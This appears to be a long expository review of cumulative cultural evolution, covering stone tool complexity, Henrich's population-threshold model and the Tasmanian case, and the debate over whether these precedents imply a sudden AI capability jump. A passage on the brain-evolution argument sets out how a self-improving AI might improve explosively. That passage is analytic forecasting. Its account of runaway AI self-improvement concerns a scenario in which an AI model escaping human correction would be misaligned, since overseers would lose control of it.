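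Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, compared ancient tools with ones that don't require cumulative culture. The baseline tools came from nonhuman primates and from experiments, including some in which inexperienced people chipped stone. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that the baseline techniques took between one and six steps. The ancient sample had 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back*.

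| Period | Steps in a toolmaking sequence |
| --- | --- |
| 3.3 million to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

Only the last group is significantly more complex than the baseline. Paige and Perreault conclude that human ancestors relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated. Other evidence from roughly this period includes hearths, controlled fire and wooden structures.

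The highest number of steps rose from 4 to 7 over about 1.2 million years and from 7 to 18 over the next 600,000. If growth was exponential within each interval, this number doubled about every 1.5 million years in the first and every 440,000 years in the second. Growth clearly accelerated, but data from three broad periods can't show whether it did so suddenly, because a steadily steepening curve could produce the same numbers.

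The sample also makes the later period look more varied, because most sites in the full dataset date from the last few thousand years and a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually complicated tool. There are no sites from South America, Asia or West Africa. But archaeologists tend to describe the most advanced tools at a site, which could make early toolmaking look more complex than it usually was.

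Cumulative culture probably began no later than 600,000 years ago. Paige and Perreault point out that earlier people may have had complex social or foraging skills that left no trace. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* (2022) dates the earliest evidence of cumulative culture to between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. Lewis and Laland report that many archaeologists see signs of it in *Homo erectus*, whose hand axes appeared about 1.8 million years ago.

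The choice of scale matters here too. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014) counts how many levels of smaller tasks a toolmaker has to fit inside larger ones. Striking a flake took four levels with the earliest widespread technique, the Oldowan, and six with the later Acheulean, a much smaller change than in the number of steps.

Toolmaking could also persist for a very long time without becoming much more complex. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap between dated Oldowan sites in Africa long enough to suggest that people had lost the ability to make tools. This fits models in which a population keeps its skills without adding to them, but it could also mean that people kept reinventing simple techniques.

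A wider range of evidence suggests that growth sped up more than once. Colagè and d’Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, list 103 innovations, including tools, burials, ornaments and poisons, with the date when each became established. Counting them by period gives:

| Period | New innovations | New innovations per 100,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
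| 3.3 million to 600,000 years ago | 18 | 0.7 |
| 600,000 to 300,000 years ago | 18 | 6 |
| 300,000 to 100,000 years ago | 15 | 7.5 |
| Last 100,000 years | 52 | 52 |

The rate rose about ninefold after 600,000 years ago, changed little for a long time, and then rose about sevenfold in the last 100,000 years. Part of the second rise may reflect better preservation and finer categories. For example, eight of the most recent innovations are different kinds of painting, engraving and carving.

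Colagè and d'Errico also used experiments, studies of traditional societies and specialists' judgment to estimate the simplest way of passing on each innovation that would have sustained it. They conclude that people could explain things to each other, perhaps with gestures and words, by 600,000 years ago, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was a "tipping point" for modern language. In their account, innovations and better ways of teaching developed together, much as Andersson and Törnberg suggest.

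This is weak evidence for a tipping point in the strict sense, because Colagè and d'Errico infer the teaching methods from the innovations themselves. Brains, lifespans and social groups were also changing over this period. Copying accuracy, inventiveness and the cost of learning could all have shifted at once, and each of these drives the onset of cumulative culture in a different model.

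## When cumulative culture collapses: population size and the Tasmanian case

Culture may also depend on how many people there are to learn from. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that a group can become too small to keep its most difficult skills, and that this happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut the island off from Australia. He gives each skill its own critical population, which makes this one of the most precise threshold claims about human culture. Researchers still dispute the argument, and the Tasmanian evidence is weaker than the theory.

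### How a group can be too small for a skill

In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most learners end up worse than that person, but a few do better, through a lucky mistake or an experiment that works. The next generation then copies the best of them. Somebody will probably do well enough to make up for what the others lose in copying if the group is large, but probably not if it is small.

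Two numbers describe the copying. The first, α, is how far learners usually fall short of the person they copy. The second, β, is how much they vary. Henrich assumes that learners' skills follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve stretched towards the high end. The stretched end pulls up the average, so the average learner falls short by α − 0.577β, where 0.577 is a mathematical constant. The best of N people, meanwhile, is on average β ln N better than the group as a whole. Average skill therefore changes in each generation by

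β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The change is zero at the critical population:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

If α is 7 and β is 1, N* is about 616. The best of 616 people is about 6.4 points above the average, and the next generation's average is about 6.4 points below that person, so the average stays the same.

The critical population is very sensitive to how hard a skill is to copy. Each increase of one in α/β multiplies the critical population by 2.7, and a skill with a ratio of 9 needs about 4,550 people. A 10% error in measuring a ratio of 7 would put the estimated critical population between about 306 and 1,240.

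Henrich illustrates the model with a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000. The table shows the change in average skill per generation, in units of β.

| α/β | Critical population | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 227 | +2.87 | +1.48 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87 | +0.48 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.52 |

The smaller group still gets better at the two easier skills, but more slowly. It starts losing the skill with a ratio of 8, which the larger group was improving. A shrinking population can therefore lose its most difficult tools while its simple ones keep improving.

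The change in skill per generation passes smoothly through zero at the critical population. The formula simplifies to β ln(N/N*), so a group 1% above the critical size gains only about 0.01β per generation, and a group 1% below it loses about as much. Burtsev's model of AI research has the same kind of smooth crossing, but here progress doesn't accelerate above the threshold. If N, α and β stay fixed, skill rises by the same amount in every generation, so the critical population separates decline from steady improvement.

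Henrich also considers learners who copy the best person only part of the time and otherwise copy their parents. If they copy the best person a tenth of the time, skill changes a tenth as fast, but the critical population stays the same. If they copy only their parents, average skill doesn't change, so the critical population no longer matters.

The model also offers a reason why a lost skill might stay lost. People may reinvent it many times, but if the group is too small, copying errors wipe it out again before it can spread.

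### What happened in Tasmania

People reached Tasmania on foot about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the sea flooded the land they had crossed and left a strait about 200 kilometres wide. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had the simplest technology of any people known at the time. By Henrich's account, their whole toolkit had about 24 items, and they hunted with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these tools and hundreds of more specialised ones, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes.

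The Tasmanians may never have had some of these tools, so the difference doesn't prove a loss, but excavations provide direct evidence of one. People in Tasmania were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At the Rocky Cape site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones were common until about 5,000 years ago and had disappeared from sites all over Tasmania by 3,800 years ago. Over the same period, stone tools became somewhat smaller and finer, which fits the prediction that simple skills can improve while difficult ones decline.

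Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He excludes children and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which leaves about 1,000 people who could have learned any one skill, or 800 if older people are also excluded. The formula implies that 800 learners can maintain skills with α/β up to about 7.3. But Henrich had no measured ratio for any Tasmanian tool, so the formula can't predict which tools should have disappeared.

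Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up tools and foods that were no longer worth the effort in their climate. Henrich replies by comparing them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived in a colder place and ate similar animals but had bows, seal nets, barbed spears and canoes with paddles. The Fuegian population was at least twice as large and stayed in contact with the mainland. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people living on islands 50 kilometres off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging groups, they tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting technology.

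The timing is harder to interpret. Bone tools lasted at least 6,500 years, or about 260 generations of 25 years, after the sea cut Tasmania off. This is consistent with the model, since a group just below the critical population loses skill very slowly. But without measurements of α and β, the model is also consistent with a loss at almost any other time.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) make the strongest criticism of the Tasmanian case in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argue that bone points are the only kind of artifact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that the points were easy to make. A toolmaker broke a long bone and rubbed the broken end on a rough surface. After the bone points disappeared, the Tasmanians still made woven baskets, bark canoes, waterproof shelters and shell necklaces, all of which were probably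 harder to make. If a decline in the number of learners had caused the loss, these harder skills should have disappeared first.

The evidence about fish is also uncertain. Henrich mentions a suggestion that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of seals butchered there. If so, the Tasmanians may never have fished, although this doesn't explain why seal bones continue in later layers while fish bones don't.

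*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2016) answered most of the criticisms but left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper. It added that researchers should consider the whole set of skills that bone tools belonged to. Henrich had suggested, for example, that people used some of the tools to make warm clothing, which would have been harder to make than the tools themselves. Clothing rarely survives, so this is hard to check. Tasmania is therefore a possible example of the process, but too uncertain to prove that it happens.

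### When density and migration replace numbers

Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas (2009) used a similar model to explain a gain in complexity. During the last ice age, more advanced tools, ornaments and musical instruments became common, but at very different times in different regions. Archaeologists call this the Upper Paleolithic transition. Powell and colleagues proposed that each region made the transition when its population became dense enough, without any change in people's mental abilities.

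*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen 2012) describes a simulation in which each child first learns from a parent, with the same kind of errors as in Henrich's model. The child can then learn from another adult who is more skilled than the parent, and is more likely to choose one who is much more skilled. People also move between groups. More migration has the same effect as enlarging a single isolated group, because it gives learners more people to choose from.

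Powell and colleagues then used genetic data to estimate when other regions reached the population density that Europe had at the start of its transition. The dates matched the archaeological record in some regions but not in others, including parts of Asia. Vaesen and colleagues object that, according to later genetic estimates, Europe's population was unusually low at the time of its transition and Africa's was shrinking at the time of its transition.

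Henrich and colleagues reply that such estimates can't separate a population's size from how divided it was. A population that splits into isolated groups can leave the same genetic traces as one that changes in size. This weakens both the later estimates as evidence against the theory and the original match as evidence for it. Powell and colleagues had tried to reduce the problem by relying on regions where populations seemed to have mixed.

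### Whether people copy the best

Both models assume that learners can recognise skilled people and choose to learn from them. Vaesen points out that this assumption is cautious in Henrich's model of skill loss, where it makes his explanation harder to establish, but optimistic in the model of growth, where it makes progress easier. It is cautious in Henrich's case because a group that loses a skill even when everybody learns from the best person would lose it faster if people chose worse teachers.

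In Vaesen's simulations of Powell and colleagues' model, population size made almost no difference, except in very small groups, when learners chose the second adult at random. It made no difference at all when they preferred adults with typical levels of skill. Even with the model's original assumption about how learners choose, a population of 1,000 could maintain skills only slightly more complex than a population of 250 could.

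The shape of the skill distribution matters less. Vaesen replaced the Gumbel distribution in Henrich's model with a normal one, which has fewer exceptionally skilled people, and found that population size still had an effect, but a weaker one. In a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 people is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. In a Gumbel distribution, the figures are about 5.4 and 7.2, so increasing the population raises the top skill level much more.

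Vaesen and colleagues cite fieldwork suggesting that people in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. Henrich and colleagues think these studies often record only the first stage of learning. For example, the Aka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa, told researchers that they had learned most skills from a parent. But the same study reports that boys and young men learn from great elephant hunters. The Aka had also recently adopted the crossbow, and its first users can't have learned about it from their parents. In laboratory studies, people also tend to copy those who are successful when some options clearly give better results.

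There is therefore good evidence that people copy the skilled to some extent, and in Henrich's model even a small amount of such copying preserves the threshold. The evidence can't show how common this copying was tens of thousands of years ago. That matters more for Powell and colleagues, because their explanation depends on the copying being strong.

Larger groups could also keep more skills for a simpler reason. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* notes that they have more potential inventors, and that a tool is less likely to be lost when more people know how to make it. Suppose each person who can make a tool has a 50% chance of passing the skill to nobody. The skill then has a 12.5% chance of disappearing in the next generation if three people have it, but only about a 0.1% chance if ten do. This protection works even if nobody can recognise the best teacher, but it doesn't depend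 on how difficult a skill is, so it is a poor explanation for losing complex tools while improving simple ones.

### Why the field studies conflict

The obvious test is whether larger populations have more tools, or more complicated ones. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other explanation. Two of them supported the theory and six didn't.

In one of the two supporting studies, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared ten societies of farmers and fishers in Oceania and found that those with larger populations had more complex fishing tools. In the other, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard, Ruttle and colleagues studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had both more kinds of tools and more complex ones.

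By contrast, in a 2005 study of 20 hunter-gatherer groups, Mark Collard and other colleagues had found that population size had no effect on toolkits. Toolkits varied instead with measures of the risk of running out of food, which suggests that people make more specialised tools where failure would be more dangerous. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* similarly attributes differences between hunter-gatherers' toolkits to risk combined with how often the groups move.

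Henrich and colleagues object that these studies counted the wrong people. In the theory, N is the number of people who share knowledge, which can be much larger than a local community. One of the studies treated nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate cultures, although Shoshone groups intermarried, formed alliances and held ceremonies together. Because such groups could learn from one another, expecting the smaller ones to have fewer kinds of tools is a bit like expecting smaller American cities to lack cars.

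The population figures were also unreliable. Henrich and colleagues compared 15 of them with an older review that had kept only groups with solid census data, and just one matched. For one Californian group, the figures were 360 and 3,900. Errors this large could hide a real effect. Several of the negative studies also used the same or similar data, so they don't amount to six independent tests.

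This is a good reason not to treat the negative studies as a refutation. But it also makes the theory hard to test, because researchers would have to reconstruct who learned from whom in societies that have since changed or disappeared. Kline and Boyd's study is stronger in this respect, because islands are easier to treat as separate populations and the analysis accounts for contact between them, but it covers only ten societies.

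The difference between farmers and hunter-gatherers may come partly from the range of population sizes. In Henrich's formula, doubling the number of learners raises the α/β that a group can maintain by only 0.7, so modest differences in population should have small effects. The farming sample ranged from a few thousand people to tens of millions, which would make an effect easier to see. But larger societies also tend to have more specialists, who can spend more time practising one skill, and Vaesen and colleagues note that neither of the supporting studies controlled for specialization.

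Kenichi Aoki raised another problem in 2018, one that would remain even if the population counts were perfect. As Derex and Mesoudi explain in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, Henrich's model is about how much an individual can do, whereas archaeologists and ethnographers usually count the tools of a whole population. The two can differ a lot, since a group of ten people who each know five tools could have anywhere from five to 50 tools in total.

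Aoki's model of the whole population's toolkit still predicts that larger populations have more tools, but the number of tools also depends on whether the population has been growing or shrinking. A growing population may not yet have all the tools it could maintain, and a shrinking one may still have tools from its past, so the growing population can have fewer tools despite being larger. A study that compares populations at one moment could therefore miss the effect of population size even if the theory is right.

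### Testing group size in the laboratory

Experiments avoid most of these problems because researchers decide who can learn from whom. Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments, from four research groups, that support an effect of group size.

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) put people in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and showed them how to make two virtual tools, a simple arrowhead and a fishing net that was harder to make but earned more. Members could then learn from one another's results. In larger groups, the tools were less likely to get worse and more likely to improve, and people were more likely to keep making both kinds. Small groups more often gave up the net and never got it back.

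Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) ran experiments in which each generation of learners taught the next, and each learner could watch either one or five teachers. In an image-editing task, learners improved over the generations only when they could watch five. In a knot-tying task that started with trained experts, skill declined in both conditions, but faster when learners had a single teacher. The knot-tying task is the closer parallel to Tasmania because it starts with a difficult skill and then limits access to teachers.

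These groups are tiny compared with a real society, but that may not matter much for testing the direction of the effect. In Henrich's formula, going from two learners to 16 helps as much as going from 500 to 4,000, since both are eightfold increases. The bigger problem is that the experiments often test something other than Henrich's model. Derex and Mesoudi point out that many let people combine what they learned from several others, which nobody does in the model. Larger groups might then do better because they have more ideas to combine, even if they aren't better at preventing losses.

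An experiment with paper aeroplanes found the opposite. Participants watched one, two or four earlier participants, and only those who watched one made planes that flew farther over time. But all participants had to spend 90 seconds on each person they watched, in a random order, and couldn't concentrate on the best. Derex and Mesoudi think this made learning harder for those who watched more people. If so, having more people to learn from helps only when learners can choose which ones to focus on.

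A study of weavers in Tonga comes closer to real life. Henrich and colleagues describe how the anthropologist Adrian Bell measured the skill of women learning an unfamiliar technique and used the results to estimate α and β. The women's skill levels followed a Gumbel distribution, as Henrich had assumed, and the estimates suggested that people could plausibly lose the skill if their instructors weren't good enough. Tongans had lost this technique after European contact, and weavers had to start reconstructing it from an old piece in a museum.

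### How connected groups should be

If contact makes a population effectively larger, more contact should help as long as the main danger is losing skills. But too much contact can make everybody do things the same way, which leaves fewer different ideas to combine.

Derex and Mesoudi describe an experiment in which people could improve a technology step by step or combine solutions from different lines of development. Fully connected groups progressed faster at first because good solutions spread quickly. Partly connected groups were slower but eventually did better because their members had explored different approaches. In simulations that also include the loss of skills, culture accumulates fastest at an intermediate level of contact, which is enough for groups to keep the skills they have but not so much that they run out of new combinations.

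The best level of contact between groups depends on what people are trying to learn. A difficult craft may require many demonstrations and repeated practice, so a brief visit from another group won't be enough to pass it on. People can pick up an easily copied improvement from a single contact. Isolation also has little benefit if progress doesn't come from combining ideas, or if people invent things so rarely that separate groups don't develop different ideas.

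Hunter-gatherers are better connected than other apes. In two studied societies, a person interacted with more than 300 adults of the same sex over a lifetime, while a male chimpanzee interacts with about 20 other males. Hunter-gatherer networks also consist of families within camps and camps within larger groups, which might help preserve different traditions. Simulations suggest this arrangement is close to the best one, but they left out the loss of skills, so it isn't clear whether that is true.

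Contact between groups that have long been separate can cause a burst of innovation. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models groups that each build up their own tools, with occasional migrants making it possible to combine them. When migration is rare, the number of tools in a group can rise temporarily, then fall as the group loses some of them. Like the bursts in Kolodny and colleagues' model, this burst doesn't require a threshold.

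Whether migration makes a population effectively larger depends on how effective size is defined. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* adapts a measure from genetics and finds that migration, as defined in its model, doesn't increase effective size. A test that uses this measure could therefore give a different answer from one that counts the people a learner can copy.

### What survives the dispute

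The best-supported part of the theory is that having too few people to learn from can limit the difficulty of the skills a group maintains. Many different models predict this under at least some conditions, and most of the experiments agree. The theory explains much less about what a particular society makes. Derex and Mesoudi describe population size as setting an upper limit, while needs such as avoiding hunger affect how close people come to it. A large population in an easy environment may have no reason to make complicated tools, so evidence that risk matters isn't necessarily evidence against the importance of population.

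In the theory, each skill also has its own critical population, rather than there being one for the whole culture, so a shrinking population should lose its skills a few at a time, starting with the hardest. A slow decline in knowledge can still make an individual tool disappear abruptly from the archaeological record. Henrich and colleagues give the example of a bow, which is useless if nobody can make the string, however well people make the other parts.

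A true tipping point would be possible if better skills also allowed the population to grow. Powell and colleagues mentioned this feedback but didn't include it in their simulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every gain of one β in skill raises the number of learners by about 10% and every loss of one β lowers it by about as much. By Henrich's formula, a group that starts 10% above the critical population would be 28% above it after ten generations and 2.8 times the critical size after 25. A group that starts 10% below would fall to 76% of the critical size after ten generations and 32% after 25.

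The two groups start out almost alike but differ almost ninefold by the end. Growth in the first group also speeds up, which never happens in the original model with a fixed population. But this calculation assumes that the skill doesn't get harder to copy as it improves. If α rises with skill, the critical population rises too, and growth stops once the critical population reaches the actual population.

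## Whether the human precedent carries over to AI

Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans have travelled to the Moon, while chimpanzees use tools as simple as stones for cracking nuts. Some people who expect a sharp threshold in AI consider this important evidence, arguing that if a modest change in the brain made such a difference, a modest improvement in AI might do the same. Critics reply that evolution wasn't selecting for technological ability, or that most of the difference comes from culture.

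### The argument from brain evolution

Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference between human and ape intelligence to better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information, rather than to brain size. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger ape brain were enough, humans would probably have appeared much sooner.

His evidence that better algorithms kept bringing benefits is that our ancestors' brains grew, even though the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. A more efficient brain could have done the same thinking with less tissue, so the extra thinking must have been worth the extra energy. He also sees no sign that each further improvement took evolution ten times as long as the last.

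Natural selection improved brains from outside, and Yudkowsky thinks the pressure it applied was fairly steady. An AI that improves itself would supply its own pressure, which would increase as the AI got smarter. He therefore expects such an AI either to get stuck or to improve explosively, with perhaps only a narrow range of outcomes in between.

A simple calculation shows how much this depends on the returns. Suppose intelligence, I, equals P^m, where P is all the effort spent on improving it so far, and that a self-improving AI adds to P at a rate equal to I. Then

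dI/dt = m · I^(2 − 1/m)

If m is 1, intelligence grows exponentially. If m is 1.5, the exponent is 1.33 and intelligence reaches infinity in finite time. If m is 0.8, the exponent is 0.75 and the percentage growth rate falls over time. Yudkowsky describes evolution's returns as linear or moderately better, which puts m at 1 or slightly above, close to the critical value. Fossils can't pin down m that precisely, and he admits that brain sizes reveal very little about how large the returns were.

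### What evolution was selecting for

The online post *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Christiano's reply at length. He argues that chimpanzees were never under much pressure to invent things or pass on knowledge. Sharing knowledge helps the group far more than the individual who shares it, and evolution mostly acts on individuals. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at technology may therefore have gone unused for a long time. Once those abilities became advantageous, progress was fast. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they should pick up such gains as soon as they become available.

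This requires two things to be true. The post gives a roughly 50% chance that there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a roughly 30% chance that developers continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their systems. If the two are independent, there is about a 15% chance that both are true.

History gives some support to the post's doubts about developers, since the field neglected neural networks for years after an influential book criticised an early version. Developers also leave most of the details to an automatic training process, and they may train for whatever is easiest to measure, much as evolution selected for something other than technology. If an idea works better with more computing power, overlooking it for years makes the eventual jump in capability bigger.

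The post also considers other reasons why apes lack advanced culture. It puts the chance at 40% that they aren't clever enough to benefit from it, 15% that they aren't clever enough to acquire such complicated skills at all, and 45% that Christiano's kind of explanation is right. In either of the first two cases, culture could take off when some other ability reached the necessary level, and AI progress could bring similar surprises.

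Christiano's reply has become stronger for AI research in particular. Companies now measure how well their models do research and try hard to improve it, so they are unlikely to leave an easy gain unused for long. But the improvements they find could still be large.

### How much of the gap is cultural?

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward and comparing quantities. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and solving a problem after watching a demonstration.

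| Group | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33–36% |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that young children have special skills for learning from others rather than greater general intelligence than chimpanzees. Those skills let children absorb a culture, which then gives them many other abilities.

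The test has limits, because the children had been using language for about a year and a human experimenter tested every species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that 18 macaques and baboons got results largely comparable to those of apes. Apes may be no better than monkeys at these tasks, or the tests may miss important differences. If the tests do miss differences, the equal scores of children and chimpanzees on physical tasks are weaker evidence of equal ability.

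Recent history gives a better reason to credit culture. People in the eleventh century had much the same brains as people today, but far simpler technology. Yudkowsky himself attributes the difference to time, because many discoveries depend on earlier ones.

Still, it is hard to separate the contributions of brains and culture. He points out that chimpanzees who could share everything they knew would probably still never understand linear algebra. According to ASU News, foraging with tools between 3.4 and 2 million years ago may itself have led to changes in brain size and lifespan that prepared the way for cumulative culture.

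If culture does explain most of the gap, learning to accumulate knowledge might have been a one-time gain that AI can't repeat, because it already learns from human writing. Yudkowsky answers that humans may be only 1% of the way past that threshold. People can't transfer a complete skill from one mind to another or make a thousand copies of Einstein, whereas AI systems could do the equivalent. He admits that the first 1% might matter more than the other 99%, but he thinks the printing press is evidence against this, because it seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing.

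*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, an online post, raises another objection, that AI training lacks the feature that made the human jump possible. Before culture, each brain learned from scratch and lost everything at death, while evolution made only a tiny change to the genes. A way to keep what each generation learned was bound to speed things up enormously. AI training doesn't throw away a lifetime of learning between tiny steps.

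This seems right about training but less so about deployed AI systems. An AI agent may work something out during a task and lose it when the task ends, unless someone saves it. Better ways to save and share such discoveries could bring a smaller version of the same gain.

### Large effects from small differences in communication

A very large gap in accumulated knowledge doesn't require a large gap in ability. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman, 2025) models a chain of learners estimating how often three outcomes occur, where the true frequencies are 70%, 20% and 10%. Each learner sees a single outcome, updates its beliefs and passes them on through a channel that can carry only a limited number of bits.

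After 20 generations, learners with less than about six bits did worse than someone learning alone, because garbled messages gave them wrong beliefs that were hard to correct. With somewhat more bits, knowledge often improved for a few generations and then levelled off. Above about nine bits, the chain did almost as well as with perfect communication. Performance rose steeply between these ranges, where a fraction of a bit could determine whether knowledge levelled off or kept improving.

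The curve is smooth, but a forecaster who checked it only at three bits and at nine would probably think it had jumped suddenly.

Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge that estimating three fixed numbers is much simpler than inventing technology. They also prove that the accuracy of the whole chain depends on how much information each learner passes on and how much new evidence each one gathers. When communication is perfect, only new evidence can improve the chain's knowledge. Software comes close to that case because a computer can copy it exactly.

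Accurate copying may also explain less about humans than many researchers thought. *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (Morgan and Feldman, 2024) compares human culture with animal cultures and with ways parents pass on traits without changing their genes. It concludes that accumulation and accurate transmission also occur in other species, and that human culture is unusual in being open-ended. If that is right, perfect copying won't be enough for AI progress to continue indefinitely. Research would also have to keep making new kinds of improvement possible.

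### Matching the cultural models to AI research

Each main part of the cultural models has a rough counterpart in AI research, but none of the matches is exact.

| Cultural models | AI research | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population | Copies of an AI model, and laboratories that learn from each other | Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes |
| Transmission fidelity | Share of an improvement that survives into the next system | Files copy exactly, so most losses come from testing and integration |
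| Cost of learning | Cost of training and experiments | A company trains a model once and can then copy it many times |
| Loss of skills | Improvements that nobody integrates | Code and results usually survive, so someone can return to them |

Exact copying removes the threshold from Henrich's model. If nothing is lost in copying (α = 0), his formula gives a critical population of 0.56, which is less than one individual. A company can preserve all the knowledge in an AI model by keeping a single copy.

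More copies of an AI can still help find improvements. In Henrich's model, making a group ten times larger raises its best result by about 2.3β, where β measures how much individual results vary. Results vary less among identical copies that try the same things, so a million more copies may help less than a few laboratories with different approaches.

Burtsev's surviving share, χ, is the closest counterpart to transmission fidelity. It can be low even when every file is copied perfectly, for example if an AI writes good code that no one has time to test. Unlike each person in Mesoudi's model, a new copy of an AI model doesn't have to learn everything again, although a new model may need expensive training.

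Improvement also gets harder in cultural evolution. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* notes that when a society's technology is highly refined, individuals struggle to come up with anything as good as what already exists. For example, a person who sets out to design a new kind of car will probably design a worse one.

The models differ most in what happens below the critical value. A human group below it loses skills or stops adding to its knowledge, but an AI laboratory with loop gain below one can continue to improve its systems. The extra boost from each improvement fades because further improvements get harder, but the laboratory doesn't lose what it has already learned.

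In the models by Henrich, Enquist and colleagues, and Burtsev, the direction of change reverses at an exact value, but the rate of change passes gradually through zero.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three models subtract one smoothly changing quantity from another, so the difference has to change smoothly too. A sudden change in one of the inputs could still cause a jump.

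### Which cultural models imply a jump?

Boyd and Richerson's model has two stable states because social learning has little benefit when nobody else has built up anything worth copying. Crossing the model's tipping point can therefore move a population from one state to the other.

AI can learn from what humans have already written down, whereas the first social learner would rarely have found someone with a Skill to copy. If that learner could always find someone with the skill, then for a skill that individuals have a 5% chance of discovering alone, the average gain from copying would rise from 4.7% of the skill's value to 94%, and there would be no barrier to cross. AI companies can also plan ahead and pay for research tools that won't be useful for years, which natural selection can't do.

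AI has the feedback between skill and population that Henrich's model leaves out, because better software means more copies. But two groups that start on opposite sides of the resulting tipping point diverge slowly at first, so this feedback supports self-amplifying progress more than a sudden break.

A missing part, like the string of a bow, is a more plausible cause of a jump. In AI research, this would be a task that only people can do and that delays everything else until AI can do it. We can't learn from the cultural models whether such a task exists, and the smooth ones are built on the assumption that it doesn't.

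### When models learn from their own outputs

Copying can still go wrong in AI when a new model learns from an older model's outputs. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that doing this repeatedly can cause *model collapse*, in which models lose rare material and variety. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) reviews that finding and the work that followed.

Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 sentences that a model writes. A sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of missing it. If the sample misses it and the next model learns only from that sample, the fact is lost, much like a skill whose last expert dies without a student.

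*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes three sources of error that build up over generations of models: samples are limited, a model may be unable to represent the data fully, and training may not find the best version of the model. Collapse typically appears within a few generations when each round includes too little fresh real data.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in a simple case, where the data follow a bell curve and every generation replaces all real data with synthetic data. The gap between the original data and the model's version is, on average, at least

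1 − exp(−T²d / (128πn))

where T is the number of generations, d is the effective number of dimensions in the data and n is the smallest sample size. A gap of zero means the two are identical, and one means they have nothing in common. If d is 100 and n is 1,000, the minimum gap is 2.5% after ten generations, 46% after 50 and 92% after 100. But keeping even 1% real data changes the picture.

Later work therefore treats collapse as conditional. Adding synthetic data to a growing collection can have very different effects from replacing the old data with it, according to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, though adding isn't always safe either. Stability also depends on how good the first model is and how the amount of training data changes.

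Checking synthetic data before training on it can turn a loss in performance into a gain. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked subset of synthetic data worked much better than unchecked data, and sometimes better than the full human-written set. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds, in a simple statistical model, that retraining on checked data can improve or degrade the result, depending on how much synthetic data there is and how biased and selective the checker is. Biased selection can also speed up model collapse.

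Model collapse shows that copying files perfectly doesn't guarantee accurate transmission from one model to the next. But it is a problem with training data, so it isn't evidence that AI research as a whole will decay. Researchers can test a new algorithm on real data, whoever invented it.

### Culture in groups of language models

Researchers have also begun to test whether groups of language models can build up knowledge together. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reports that people in experiments were more likely to build up knowledge when they had teaching or language. Some of these experiments had people pass paper aeroplanes or baskets down a chain. Knowledge could build up even when people didn't understand why a design worked, as long as they copied the successful ones.

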